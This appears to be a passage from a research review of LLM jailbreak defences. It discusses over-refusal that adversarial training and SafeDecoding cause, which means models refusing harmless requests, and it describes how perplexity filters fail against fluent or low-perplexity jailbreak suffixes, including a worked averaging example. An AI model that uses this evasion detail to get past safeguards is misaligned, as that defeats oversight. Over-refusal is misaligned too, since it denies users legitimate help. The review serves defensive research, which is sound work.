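Ordinary tests of usefulness can miss over-refusal. After CAT, Llama 3 still answered 85% of everyday instructions, but its compliance on XSTest fell from 98% to 18%.

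Wang and colleagues report that APL raised Mistral's false refusal rate on XSTest from 20.00% to 40.89%. They say they measured this on 250 harmless prompts, but nearly all their XSTest percentages match a whole number of prompts out of 450, the size of the full benchmark, which also contains 200 harmful prompts. If they counted refusals over all 450, a model that refused only the harmful prompts would score 44.4%. That would also explain why they report 44.00% for the original Llama 3, which answered almost every harmless XSTest prompt in Coalson and Hong's tests. Some of the apparent increase in false refusals may therefore be Mistral correctly refusing harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that APL causes more false refusals, but their published figure probably doesn't measure the increase accurately.

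The usual remedy is to add harmless requests to the training. Bullwinkel and colleagues reward the defender for helpful answers to them, while Coalson and Hong penalise it for moving away from the original model's answers. On Gemma 2 2B, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 2 increased compliance with harmless requests from 40.8% to 94.5%, but also raised the average success rate of four attacks from 0.1% to 1.8%. That seems a very good trade-off, although the training data included 200 XSTest prompts, which probably helped the model on the other XSTest prompts used to test it.

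Adding harmless requests to the training data doesn't always prevent over-refusal. AdvGame's attacker searches for harmless requests that the defender will refuse, yet training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless requests from 98.8% to 69.9%. The same model's compliance on XSTest rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so testing only on XSTest would have suggested that the training had reduced over-refusal.

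Defences that leave the model's weights unchanged can also make the model less useful. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, tested SafeDecoding, which mixes the model's token probabilities with those of a second model trained to be safer. On Vicuna, it cut GCG's success rate from 96% to zero and PAIR's from 76% to 4%. But the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that Vicuna answered fell from 79.2% to 49.9%, and its accuracy on primary-school mathematics fell from 21.5% to 10.5%. A much lighter defence, which only reminds the model in its prompt to be responsible, cut the share of such requests that Qwen3 answered from 60.0% to 45.8%.

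Shen and colleagues found that no single mixing strength gave both high safety and high usefulness. Their method has the model rate the risk of each prompt, then chooses a strong or weak setting based on that rating. It preserved more of Vicuna's mathematical ability, but Vicuna still answered only 65.0% of the harmless requests.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects unusual-looking prompts before the chat model answers them. A language model, which can be small, calculates the prompt's perplexity, and the filter blocks the prompt if it exceeds a threshold. This works well against GCG's gibberish suffixes.

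The threshold determines how many harmless prompts the filter blocks. Computer code, rare languages and bad typing can have high perplexity. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack and the filter blocks 1% of harmless prompts, it will block about ten harmless prompts for every attack it could stop. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) avoids this by using the lowest threshold that lets through every original prompt in its data. A single harmless prompt with unusually high perplexity can then raise the threshold and let more attacks through.

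Li and Liu tested a filter with a threshold of 1,000, applied to the whole prompt. These are average success rates on 13 models with eight suffixes per request:

| Suffixes | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% |
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% |
| Logit-gap steering | 76.9% | 76.0% |

The logit-gap suffixes are built mainly from words and phrases to which the models assign high probability. A typical one has a perplexity of 23, compared with about 30,000 for a GCG suffix. A few of the eight are much less fluent, but filtering those out makes little difference while the others still work.

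The random suffixes aren't fluent, but most of them passed the filter because their perplexity was typically 871, just below the threshold. The filter's effectiveness also depends on which model measures perplexity. When Li and Liu used GPT-2 instead of Llama-3.2-1B, GCG still succeeded on 13.9% of requests.

A filter that measures the whole prompt can also miss a gibberish suffix, because perplexity averages over tokens. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 20,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is the geometric mean, about 632, which is below the threshold. A filter that measured short stretches of text separately would catch this suffix, but it would also be more likely to block a harmless prompt for one odd phrase.

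Stricter perplexity filtering doesn't help much against attacks that produce ordinary language, such as PAIR. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled the prompts from several attacks and removed those with the highest perplexity. Raising the share removed from 10% to 20% halved the remaining GCG prompts, from 424 to 213, but removed only two of the 1,040 from AutoDAN. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks.

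Perplexity measures how unusual a prompt's text is, so filtering on it can miss harmful requests written in ordinary language. Developers can also use safeguards outside the model that judge the content of text, such as a classifier that checks each response before the user sees it.
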